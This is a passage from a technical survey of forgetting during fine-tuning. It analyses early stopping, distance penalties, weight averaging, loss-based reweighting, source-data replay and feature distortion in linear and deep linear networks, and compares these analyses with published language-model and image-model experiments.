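The fine-tuning experiments of Bethune and colleagues provide measurements across model sizes. Without any pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix, their formula for the rise in pretraining loss is

$$A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{W^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct target tokens, $W$ is the number of weights and the other symbols are constants fitted for each domain (here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the share of rotated dimensions). The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.32 for a collection of web pages and 0.81 for a collection of books. From the smallest model to the largest, which has 31 times as many weights, the first term therefore shrank by a factor of 3 for the web pages and 16 for the books. The constant $E$ did not shrink.

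In the fits, forgetting rises with target data and falls with model size, as the linear theory predicts, but the details match less well. In Goldfarb and Hand's bound, and in the formula for full rotations, only the ratio of examples to weights matters, so a tenfold increase in both should leave forgetting unchanged. In the fits, model size has a much larger exponent than target data (0.81 against 0.48 for books and 0.53 against 0.10 for Wikipedia), so increasing both tenfold would roughly halve the first term for books and cut it by nearly two-thirds for Wikipedia.

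Bethune and colleagues' experiments also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They pretrained each model on about 100 tokens per weight, whereas the theorem requires at least 17 weights per example in both tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning text also shares vocabulary, grammar and facts with pretraining text, so it isn't a random rotation of it. This overlap probably puts the two at intermediate similarity, where the theory predicts little benefit from adding weights to an already large model. In the experiments, domains far from the pretraining data caused more forgetting than close ones. A highly overparameterized linear model predicts that forgetting increases with dissimilarity only up to a point, then decreases.

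Bethune and colleagues propose instead that a small model lacks the capacity for both tasks, so it gives up some performance on the pretraining data to memorize the target text, while a large model has room for both. In a linear model, this explanation depends on whether any weights can solve both tasks, whereas near-orthogonality affects whether gradient descent disturbs the source task even when such weights exist. Both explanations predict less forgetting in larger models, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

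Larger models may also forget less because they usually predict the target text better before fine-tuning and so need less correction. In the two-vector formula, forgetting is proportional to the square of the initial target error, so halving that error would cut forgetting to a quarter if the overlap between the tasks stayed the same. The larger models in these experiments also saw more text in pretraining, 100 billion tokens for the largest against 5.1 billion for the smallest, so the effects of size and pretraining data are hard to separate.

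The larger models' lower learning rate is a further complication. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned every model at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, which was about three times lower for the two largest models than for the three smallest. This difference is unlikely to fully explain why the larger models forgot less, because a formula fitted only to the three smallest models, which all used the same rate, predicted the larger models' losses well. A cleaner test of the linear account would compare models of different sizes that start with equal losses on both tasks and use the same fine-tuning rate. If the larger models still forgot less, a smaller initial error could not be the reason, but the smaller models' limited capacity could be.

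## Early stopping, weight averaging and replay of source data

The exact time course derived earlier assumes unlimited target data, so its target loss never rises. Real fine-tuning sets are limited and contain errors, and gradient descent fits those errors too. Developers can limit the damage in several ways, most of which amount, in a linear model, to a rule for how far the weights should move in each direction.

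### How fine-tuning comes to fit noise

Suppose there are $N$ target examples, the noise in their answers has variance $\sigma^2$, and the covariance of the sampled inputs is exactly $H$. The weights that best fit this sample are $w_T + \xi$ instead of $w_T$, where $\xi_i$ is a random error of variance $\sigma^2/(N\lambda_i)$. Gradient descent moves toward that point. With shared eigenvectors, $\delta = w_T - w_S$, and $c_i = 1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ as the share of the distance covered after $t$ steps, the expected losses are

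$$\text{target excess risk} = \tfrac12\sum_i\Big[\lambda_i(1-c_i)^2\delta_i^2 + c_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big],$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i c_i^2\Big(\delta_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\lambda_i}\Big).$$

The first part of the target risk is the bias and the second is the variance. The target risk in direction $i$ is lowest when

$$c_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma^2/(N\lambda_i)}.$$

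Gradient descent quickly learns the weights in directions where the target inputs vary a lot, and the data determine those weights accurately. In directions where the inputs vary little, learning is slow and the estimates are noisy. So if the gaps $\delta_i$ are similar in size, fine-tuning fits mostly signal at first and mostly noise later.

For example, let $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = (1, 0.1)$ and $\mu = (0.1, 1)$ as before, with $\delta = (1, 0.3)$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $N = 50$. In the second direction, the squared gap is 0.09 and the variance of the estimate is 0.2.

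| Fine-tuning steps | Target excess risk | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| 37 | 0.0129 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.0146 | 0.109 |
| 300 | 0.0191 | 0.182 |
| No limit | 0.0200 | 0.196 |

The target risk is lowest at step 37. Training past that step raises the risk by 55% and triples the forgetting. About half of the final forgetting comes from fitted noise, so this half would occur even if the two tasks had the same correct weights. Bethune and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, described earlier, followed the same pattern.

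### Stopping early or penalizing distance

Instead of stopping early, a developer can train to convergence with the penalty that Dar and colleagues put on the distance from the pretrained weights. In the notation used here, it is

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{2N}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{\nu}{2}\|w - w_S\|^2.$$

Setting the gradient to zero in direction $i$ gives $c_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\nu)$. For small steps, stopping at step $t$ gives $c_i \approx 1-e^{-\lambda_i\eta t}$. When $\lambda_i$ is small, the first share is about $\lambda_i/\nu$ and the second about $\lambda_i\eta t$, and when $\lambda_i$ is large, both are close to 1. The two methods therefore roughly match when

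$$\nu = \frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

The match is only approximate. At $\lambda_i\eta t = 1$, early stopping has closed 63% of the gap and the penalty 50%. Early stopping always closes more of the gap than the penalty does, but never by more than about 20 percentage points.

If every squared gap $\delta_i^2$ has the same size $\zeta$, Dar and colleagues' best penalty becomes $\nu = \sigma^2/(N\zeta)$. It gives the best share $c_i$ in every direction at once, and the matching stopping time is

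$$t \approx \frac{N\zeta}{\eta\sigma^2}.$$

The number of steps that minimizes the target risk doubles when the amount of target data doubles and halves when the noise variance doubles. A developer who also cares about the source task should use a stronger penalty or stop sooner.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* derives a stopping rule of this kind for a linearized transformer trained on a regression task. The rule depends on the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel on the target examples, the noise level and the distance between the pretrained function and the target function. If the network is wide enough, the squared error at the chosen step is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Developers don't know the noise level or the distance, so they usually stop when the loss on held-out target examples begins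 to rise.

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on language models in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on Dolly, a set of instructions with example answers, and tested the result on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The score fell quickly with additional passes through the data. Fine-tuning with early stopping scored 5.68, and adding the distance penalty raised this to 5.78.

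A penalty on the size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero, did slightly better, at 5.84. It also beat the distance penalty on Qwen2-7B, but not on Gemma-2-9B. The linear model predicts the opposite for Llama and Qwen unless zero is a better estimate of the target weights than the pretrained weights are, which is implausible for a language model.

### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

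Weight averaging takes a finished fine-tuned model and moves it part of the way back:

$$w_\tau = (1-\tau)\,w_S + \tau\,w_{\text{ft}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights and $\tau$ is their share in the average. Averaging multiplies the movement in every direction by the same $\tau$, whereas early stopping mostly reduces movement in the slow directions.

Without noise, and with fine-tuning run all the way to $w_T$, the sum of the two excess risks is

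$$\tfrac12\big[\tau^2 A + (1-\tau)^2 B\big], \qquad A = \delta^\top G\delta, \quad B = \delta^\top H\delta.$$

The best share is $\tau = B/(A+B)$, and the sum there is always lower than at either end. The midpoint beats both ends only if neither $A$ nor $B$ is more than three times the other.

In the house-price example, buyers pay 3 per unit of floor area in the source data and 4 in the target data. If floor area has variance 1 in both, then $A = B = 1$. The summed loss is 0.5 at either model's weight (3 or 4) and 0.25 at their average, 3.5.

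Now suppose floor area has a variance of 5 in the source data, so that $A = 5$. The summed loss is still 0.5 for the pretrained model, but it is 2.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0.75 for the equal average of the two, so averaging equally is now worse than keeping the pretrained model. With $\tau = 1/6$ the summed loss is 0.42, slightly lower than the pretrained model's.

In a linear model, averaging the weights also averages the predictions. In a network that is nonlinear in its weights, this holds only approximately. For example, the network $f = abx$ computes $2x$ with weights $(a, b) = (2, 1)$ and $6x$ with weights $(3, 2)$. The average of these predictions is $4x$, but the network with the average weights computes $3.75x$.

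#### Averaging with noisy target data

Noise gives averaging a second use, because it can then improve the target task itself. Replacing $c_i$ by $\tau c_i$ in the formula for the target risk gives

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\Big[\lambda_i(1-\tau c_i)^2\delta_i^2 + \tau^2c_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big].$$

A smaller $\tau$ increases the bias and reduces the variance. Hao and colleagues use this trade-off to explain their results. In their model, pretraining fits its data exactly, and fine-tuning either fits its data exactly or uses a distance penalty, which stands in for early stopping. Each task's true weights are the sum of a shared part and a random part specific to that task. In the target task, the random part has variance $\zeta$ in each direction.

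Source inputs vary along far more directions than there are examples, so when a model fits the examples exactly, the noise it fits is spread thinly and does little harm. Target inputs vary along only somewhat more directions than there are examples, so an exact fit does considerable harm, which Hao and colleagues call overadaptation. They prove that, with high probability, a suitable penalty beats exact fitting on the target task and that averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models can improve on either one.

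The proof of the second result, that averaging helps the target task, covers only penalties weaker than $\sigma^2/(N\zeta)$, the best penalty for that task. At exactly that penalty, Hao and colleagues' formula for the best share of fine-tuned weights gives 1, so averaging no longer improves the target task. In this model, averaging corrects for too weak a penalty, but their broader claim that it is more effective than regularization doesn't hold for target loss against a well-tuned penalty.

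Averaging has a stronger case when both tasks count. Suppose that $G$ and $H$ agree in every direction that fine-tuning changes, as they do in Hao and colleagues' model. Minimizing the summed loss then gives

$$c_i = \tfrac12\cdot\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2/(N\zeta)},$$

which is the midpoint between the pretrained model and the model with the best penalty for the target. No distance penalty alone can produce these shares, because a penalty weak enough to suit the flatter directions lets the steepest ones move almost all the way.

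In the language-model experiments, averaging raised the MT-Bench score of every penalized model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Distance penalty | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Distance penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |
| Pull toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Pull toward zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

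Averaging raised the score in every comparison, by 0.07 to 0.29 points, though these gains are small for an 80-question test. At a given MT-Bench score, averaged Llama-3-8B models also kept more accuracy on two general tests, one of common sense and one of academic knowledge.

These scores don't show that averaging removed fitted noise. MT-Bench includes questions on mathematics, coding, science and the humanities, so a model that recovers abilities from pretraining will score better on it even if its loss on new Dolly examples doesn't fall. Loss on held-out fine-tuning data would test the bias and variance argument more directly.

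### Giving more weight to easy examples

Averaging and distance penalties act on the weights. Sanyal and colleagues act on the target data instead, with a method they call FLOW. Before fine-tuning, they compute the pretrained model's loss $\ell_j$ on each target example $j$ and give that example the fixed weight

$$\exp(-\ell_j/T),$$

where the temperature $T$ is usually the median of these losses. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss has a weight of 0.05. Fine-tuning then minimizes the weighted loss. The method needs no source data.

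The linear model shows why this slows forgetting. Without noise, the pretrained model's error on an input $x$ is $\delta^\top x$ in size, so its loss is high exactly on inputs that extend far along the gap between the tasks. Giving those inputs little weight makes the target loss flatter along the gap. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the variance along the gap falls, relative to the other directions, by the factor

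$$\frac{T}{T + 2\|\delta\|^2}.$$

At the median temperature this factor is about 0.19, so the weighted loss is roughly five times flatter in the one direction the weights need to move. The path is a straight line from $w_S$ to $w_T$, so stopping anywhere on it gives the same weights as a weighted average of the two.

The methods differ once inputs along the gap are correlated with inputs in another direction. Let $e = w_S - w_T$, and let $u$ be a perpendicular direction of length 1 in which the inputs have correlation $\rho$ with those along $e$. Sanyal and colleagues prove that after enough steps the weights are approximately

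$$w_T + \gamma\big(e - \beta\rho\,\|e\|\,u\big).$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, increases with the temperature. Each step multiplies $\gamma$ by $(1+\beta\rho^2)/(1+\beta)$. Training stalls along the direction in brackets, along which the weighted target inputs vary least. The term in $u$ moves the weights off the line between $w_S$ and $w_T$, to points that averaging cannot reach. As $\beta$ goes to zero, this term vanishes and the path approaches the line, so FLOW with the best settings does at least as well on the summed loss as the best average.

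For example, let $\rho = 0.8$. With the learning rate that Sanyal and colleagues analyse, ordinary fine-tuning leaves 11% of the gap after ten steps. Under FLOW, the slow component still has 28% of its initial size if the temperature is $0.43\,\|\delta\|^2$, which is close to the median, and 72% if the temperature is $0.07\,\|\delta\|^2$.

FLOW therefore only delays convergence in this model. With noiseless answers and unlimited data, the weighted and unweighted losses have the same minimum, $w_T$, so FLOW needs a limit on the number of steps to keep any benefit. Sanyal and colleagues say the stalling protects against overfitting to the target task, but their analysis has no noise to overfit. Noisy answers might strengthen the case for FLOW, since a capable pretrained model will often have a high loss on a wrong answer, and FLOW then gives that example little weight. But it gives equally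 little weight to correct answers the model hasn't learned yet.

The experiments compared FLOW with a distance penalty and with averaging at the midpoint, using two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The target data were 395,000 worked mathematics problems. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test that measures target performance, and on MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP (coding), which measure forgetting.

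| Method | Gemma: maths | Gemma: knowledge | Gemma: coding | Llama: maths | Llama: knowledge | Llama: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| Averaging at the midpoint | 53.3 | 50.1 | 25.6 | 57.0 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Distance penalty | 62.9 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 66.9 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
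| FLOW | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

FLOW and the distance penalty both prevent most of the forgetting with little loss in target-task performance. FLOW prevents somewhat more forgetting but gives slightly smaller target-task gains, so its advantage over the simpler method is small here.

It was larger in image models. A network pretrained on the ImageNet photographs had 79% accuracy on them. After fine-tuning on other image collections, its ImageNet accuracy was 37% with ordinary fine-tuning, 45% with the distance penalty, 62% with averaging and 76% with FLOW. But FLOW reached only 86% accuracy on the new images, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 92%.

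Averaging lowered the language models' score on the mathematics test by ten points, but it raised the target score in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Both results are possible in the linear model. Let $S = \sum_i\lambda_i\delta_i^2$ measure the gap between the tasks and $V$ be $\sigma^2/N$ times the number of directions. After fine-tuning to convergence, averaging at the midpoint lowers the target loss only if $V$ is more than a third of $S$. For the language models, $V$ is probably small because there were 395,000 examples, and $S$ is probably large because the base model starts at 25%. Sanyal and colleagues also fixed the average at the midpoint, and giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share would presumably have reduced the score less.

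### Replaying source data

Replay mixes source data into the fine-tuning data. If a share $p$ of the examples comes from the source, fine-tuning minimizes $(1-p)L_T + pL_S$. With shared eigenvectors and unlimited data of both kinds, it ends with

$$c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu_i}, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mu_i.$$

Replay is therefore a distance penalty that is strongest in the directions to which the source task is most sensitive. A uniform penalty does not depend on $G$, so it restrains every direction equally.

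The earlier example with $\lambda = (1, 0.1)$, $\mu = (0.1, 1)$, $\delta = (1,1)$ and no noise shows how much this information helps. The table lists each remedy at the setting that gives it the lowest summed loss.

| Remedy | Gap closed in direction 1 | Gap closed in direction 2 | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Averaging, $\tau = 0.5$ | 50% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Distance penalty, $\nu = 0.32$ | 76% | 24% | 0.115 |
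| Early stopping at step 19 | 86% | 17% | 0.096 |
| Replay, $p = 0.5$ | 91% | 9% | 0.091 |

Equal shares of source and target data minimize the summed loss by definition, so no remedy can do better than the last row. Early stopping comes close only because the direction learned slowly during fine-tuning is also the one that affects the source loss most. If the source had the same covariance as the target, the best solution would close half of the gap in each direction, so averaging and replay would both reach a summed loss of 0.275, and early stopping would reach 0.294.

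#### How much replay prevents forgetting

Bethune and colleagues tested replay systematically in the fine-tuning runs described earlier, with source shares of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5%. They conclude that a share of 1% is enough to prevent the model from forgetting its pretraining data. Their formula for the rise in pretraining loss extends the one given in the previous section:

$$A\,\frac{D^\beta}{\big((1+Bp)\,W\big)^\alpha} + E,$$

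where $B$ is a further fitted constant and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Replay has the same effect in this formula as enlarging the model by a factor of $1 + Bp$. For a collection of mathematics exercises $B$ is about 9,100, so 1% replay counts as a 92-fold increase in model size. For Wikipedia $B$ is 287, and the same share counts as a fourfold increase.

With the fitted constants, 1% replay removes 96% of the first term for the mathematics exercises but only about half of it for Wikipedia, where the term is much smaller without replay. For the smallest model and 30 million target tokens, the first term falls from about 1.8 to 0.06 for the exercises and from 0.12 to 0.06 for Wikipedia. The constant $E$ remains in both cases. So 1% replay prevents nearly all of the forgetting when there is a lot of it, but pretraining loss still rises slightly in every case.

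In the linear model, it is surprising that so little source data can reduce forgetting so much. In the two-direction example, 1% replay lowers forgetting only from 0.55 to 0.46. For 1% replay to cut forgetting in a direction by 90%, the source loss there must be more than 200 times as steep as the target loss. Narrow target data could produce such ratios, because exercises of a fixed form hardly vary in most of the ways that web text does. Fitted noise also causes the most forgetting in these directions, since its contribution is proportional to $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. If this is right, a little replay removes the forgetting that noise causes and leaves most of the real conflict between the tasks. Bethune and colleagues instead explain the effect by saying that replay reserves part of the model's capacity for the source task and that the pretrained features use this part very efficiently. They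 did not measure the steepness of either loss, so their data do not show which explanation is right.

Replay also uses little source text in absolute terms. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 source tokens when its loss on new target text was lowest. A small stock of source text stops working when there is a lot of target data, because the long training run repeats it until the model overfits it too.

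#### How replay can help the target task

Replay usually hurts performance on the target task, but a little should help when the target data are noisy. A converged model has $c_i = 1$ in every direction. Lowering each $c_i$ slightly raises the bias in proportion to the square of the change and reduces the variance in proportion to the change itself. Some replay therefore always lowers the expected target loss in the linear model if source data are plentiful. The best amount of replay is larger when target data are scarce and the tasks are close.

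Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, illustrate this with a linear regression with 400 weights. They draw the source weights from a standard Gaussian and add noise of variance 0.1 to each to get the target weights. In both tasks, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and the noise in the answers also has variance 1. Fine-tuning again makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the target examples.

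If pretraining has found the source weights accurately, the earlier risk formula for exact fitting gives an expected squared error, with $n < 399$ target examples, of

$$40\Big(1-\frac{n}{400}\Big) + \frac{n}{399-n}.$$

The error of fine-tuning alone falls from 40 with no target examples to about 12 with 336, then rises above 40 at around 390 as fitted noise comes to dominate the error. This is the double descent peak described earlier. Kotha and Liang found that adding source examples to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced this overfitting and, for an intermediate number of target examples, gave a lower error than fine-tuning alone.

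A tuned ridge penalty did much better than replay in the same simulation. This is expected, because the gap between the tasks has the same average size in every direction, and a tuned ridge penalty is the best possible estimator in that case. Replay pulls the estimate toward the same point as the penalty does, but adds the randomness of the replayed examples. Replay could do better than a uniform penalty if the two tasks agreed most closely in the directions where the source inputs vary most.

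For language models, Kotha and Liang pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They kept the total number of training steps fixed and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the target data separately for the baseline without replay. They report that this baseline would need 1.87 times as much target data to match the loss with replay for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

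The order fits the linear model if overlap with the pretraining text indicates the size of the gap. The web text had been filtered to remove code, so code was the furthest from it, and code tolerated the least replay. The benefit of replay also disappeared when the models had already seen three-quarters of the target data during pretraining. Bethune and colleagues found that replay only slightly affected target loss, with a visible gain when target data were scarce, but they tried no replay share above 5%.

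In the language models, unlike in the simulation, regularization did worse than replay. Kotha and Liang tried weight decay, which they regard as the natural counterpart of ridge regression, and it barely improved the loss. But weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, while the ridge penalty in their simulation pulls them toward the pretrained weights. The distance penalty is a closer counterpart, and the weight-decay result is weak evidence of how that penalty would compare with replay.

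They also tested replay on Llama 3.1 8B, using public datasets in place of Meta's unreleased training data. Accuracy on a web-navigation task was 33% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. Replaying general web text while training on 200 million tokens of Basque improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. If developers keep all the target data, a source share of $p$ multiplies the number of fine-tuning steps by $1/(1-p)$. The extra compute is usually manageable when target data are scarce.

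Reduced overfitting may not fully explain these gains. Kotha and Liang saw the training loss jump in the first few steps of fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates, before it fell below its starting value. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. Full-batch gradient descent on a linear model has no such jump unless the learning rate is too high to converge, so the formulas above don't include this possible benefit of replay.

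## Linear networks with several layers and linear attention

In linear regression and in a linearized network, fine-tuning changes only how strongly the model uses each feature. In a model that multiplies several layers of weights together, fine-tuning can also change the features. Because all inputs pass through the same later layers, training on one kind of input can alter predictions on inputs orthogonal to it, which cannot happen in linear regression.

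### A new head on pretrained features

Developers who adapt an image classifier usually keep the layers that compute its features and replace the last layer, called the head, because the new task has different classes. They can train the head alone or train all layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare these choices in a two-layer linear model,

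$$f(x) = v^\top B x,$$

where the matrix $B$ turns $d$ inputs into a smaller number $k$ of features and $v$ is the head. Let $r = XB^\top v - y$ be the errors on the target examples. The gradients of the summed squared error are

$$\nabla_v = 2BX^\top r, \qquad \nabla_B = 2\,v\,r^\top X.$$

Every row of the second gradient is a weighted sum of target inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, then $Xu = 0$, so fine-tuning never changes the features $Bu$. The head does change. Training fits it to the altered features of target inputs, but the model also applies it to the unaltered features of inputs orthogonal to them. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

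For example, suppose there are two inputs and one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so that $B = (1, 1)$. The correct rule is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, which a head of 2 produces without changing the feature. But $x_2$ is always zero in the target data, so training can fit the data by raising the head, the feature's weight on $x_1$, or both. With small steps, the square of the head minus the square of that weight stays constant, which determines where training ends.

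| Starting head | Final feature weight on $x_1$ | Final prediction weight on $x_2$ (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.91 |

All five models fit the target data perfectly, but only the one that started with the correct head also predicts correctly on $x_2$. If the features stay frozen, the head alone has to reach 2, and the prediction on $x_2$ is then correct too.

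The second row can also describe forgetting. Suppose the source rule was $x_1 + x_2$ and the developer kept the pretrained head of 1. Fine-tuning then moves the weight on $x_2$ from 1 to 1.41, although the target data contain no information about $x_2$. In linear regression, the weight would have stayed at 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Let $v_0$ be the starting head, $v_*$ the best head, $\varepsilon$ the error in the pretrained features and $\Sigma$ the average of $xx^\top$ over the test inputs. If the rows of $B$ start out at right angles to each other with length 1, then at every moment of fine-tuning

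$$\sqrt{L_{\text{test}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left[\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_T\|)}{(1+\|w_T\|)^2} - \varepsilon\right],$$

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2\big|.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the target inputs, and $\varphi$ measures how wrong the starting head is. Because the bound holds throughout training, early stopping cannot remove the error. The model is wrong outside the target inputs if the head stays far from $v_*$. It is also wrong there if the head moves a long way, because the features on the target inputs must then have changed a lot too. The bound is loose, though, and in the example above with a starting head of 0 and $B$ rescaled to length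 1, it guarantees a squared error of at least 0.15, while the actual error is 1.12.

#### Fitting the head first

Both gradients are proportional to the errors $r$. If a developer trains the head alone before training everything, the second stage starts with small errors, so the features change only as much as is needed to remove the remaining errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that this avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect. That case is almost trivial, because the head then fits the target data exactly and the second stage has nothing to correct. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

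Training all layers has an advantage when the features are imperfect. There may be no head on the frozen features that fits the target data exactly, but full fine-tuning can adjust the features until the model fits. The theory therefore predicts that full fine-tuning does better than training only the head on new data similar to the target data, and worse on very different data.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image networks in 2022. They trained each network on one dataset, then tested it on new images from that dataset and on images from a shifted dataset. The table gives percent accuracy.

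| Test data | All layers | Head only | Head first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a near-replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

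Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely. Training the head first, then the whole network, gave the highest accuracy on nine. The sketch dataset accounts for an unusually large part of the average gap, and full fine-tuning did worse on it even when tested on new sketches. Without that dataset, the advantage of head-only training on shifted data falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

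The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the shifted data, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training, as the bound on the whole training path would suggest. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning was more accurate on shifted data too, by 71% to 66%, which also fits the theory. On one of the animal datasets, features moved by an average of 0.0188 on images from the training distribution and 0.0167 on shifted images. The theory predicts less movement on shifted images, but in its idealized case features do not move at all outside the target inputs, so real shifted images evidently share most of their directions with the training images.

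Anguita and colleagues place later work by Tomihari and Sato in the same line of research and summarize its lesson as better results on the training distribution and possible harm outside it. A separate group, working at the same time as Kumar and colleagues, found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models also reduced the conflict. Training the head first is less relevant for language models, since developers usually keep the pretrained output layer, which starts out far from random. For these models, Kumar and colleagues suggest training a few added input vectors first and then the whole network. The more general effect, in which changes spread to unrelated inputs through shared layers, doesn't depend on a new head.

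### What additional depth does

With more layers, this carry-over gets stronger. In 2021, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, derived where fine-tuning ends in a deep linear network with $L$ layers. They assume that pretraining found $w_S$ exactly from a very small starting point, which keeps the layers balanced in size, and that fine-tuning fits noiseless target data exactly. With $P$ again the projection onto the span of the target inputs, the final weights are

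$$w_\infty = Pw_T + \left(\frac{\|w_\infty\|}{\|w_S\|}\right)^{(L-1)/L}(I-P)\,w_S.$$

For $L = 1$, the factor in front of the second term is 1, which gives the earlier linear regression result. With more layers, fine-tuning also rescales the part of $w_S$ outside the span. As $L$ grows to infinity, the factor approaches $\|Pw_T\|/\|Pw_S\|$, the ratio by which fine-tuning changes the norm of the part inside the span.

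In this example, $w_S = (1, 1)$, and the target data vary only along the first input and require a weight of 2 on that input. The weight on the second input then ends at the following values.

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on second input | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

Whether this helps depends on the part of the target rule that the target data don't cover. If the rule is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, a very deep network learns all of it from a single example. Shachaf and colleagues prove this for any target weights that are a positive multiple of the source weights. In the earlier one-weight example, a source weight of 3 was a worse start than zero for a target weight of 1. Such a difference in scale does no harm in a deep network, because only the direction of the weights matters. If the target rule is $2x_1 + x_2$, linear regression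 leaves the second weight at its correct value, while the deep network changes it to a wrong one.

The carry-over increases forgetting in both cases, because the source task requires a weight of 1 on the second input whatever the target rule is. If both source inputs have variance 1, forgetting (again without the factor ½) rises from 1 with one layer to 1.09 with two and 2 in the deep limit. Depth can therefore improve the target task and increase forgetting through the same carry-over.

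#### When frozen features fail

Shachaf and colleagues also prove that freezing the first layer of their network restricts the fine-tuned model to multiples of $w_S$, which seems to contradict the advice to train the head alone. More target data don't help, and in their simulations the frozen model's error stayed constant as the data increased.

The two papers disagree because they assume different features. Kumar and colleagues start from a set of $k$ features that is nearly sufficient for the target task. Shachaf and colleagues pretrain on one task from very small starting weights, and the first layer then learns a single feature, the answer to the source task. They suggest using larger starting weights or several source tasks to get richer features. Freezing the pretrained features works if they include what the target task needs, and fails if pretraining kept only what the source task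 needed. A language model learns to predict very varied text, which puts it closer to the case Kumar and colleagues study, though a particular target task may still need something that pretraining discarded.

### Features reused, refined or lost

Diagonal linear networks allow a more exact account of what happens to each feature. Anguita and colleagues, who reset the output layer and the prediction between the two stages, work out which solution fine-tuning selects when there are too few target examples to determine it. Among all weights $\beta$ that fit the target data, training then finds those with the lowest total penalty. With $\beta^S_i$ as the pretrained weight on input $i$, the penalty for that input is

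$$\frac{K_i}{4}\Big(1 - \sqrt{1+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\,z\Big), \qquad z = \frac{2\beta_i}{K_i},$$

$$K_i = 2(1+h)\Big(c + \sqrt{c^2 + (\beta^S_i)^2}\Big) + \gamma^2.$$

The constant $c$ measures how large the weights were before pretraining. The constant $h$, between −1 and 1, is positive if the hidden layer had the larger weights and negative if the output layer did. The reset output weights have size $\gamma$.

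A feature that pretraining used heavily has a large $K_i$, so using it again incurs a smaller penalty. With $h = 0$ and negligible $c$ and $\gamma$, a final weight of 1 has a penalty of 0.23 if the pretrained weight was 1, 1.05 if it was 0.1 and 2.15 if it was 0.01. The shape of the penalty also depends on $K_i$. The penalty grows like $\beta_i^2$ while $\beta_i$ is small compared with $K_i$, which spreads the solution over many features, and roughly in proportion to $|\beta_i|$ when $\beta_i$ is large, which favours solutions with few features.

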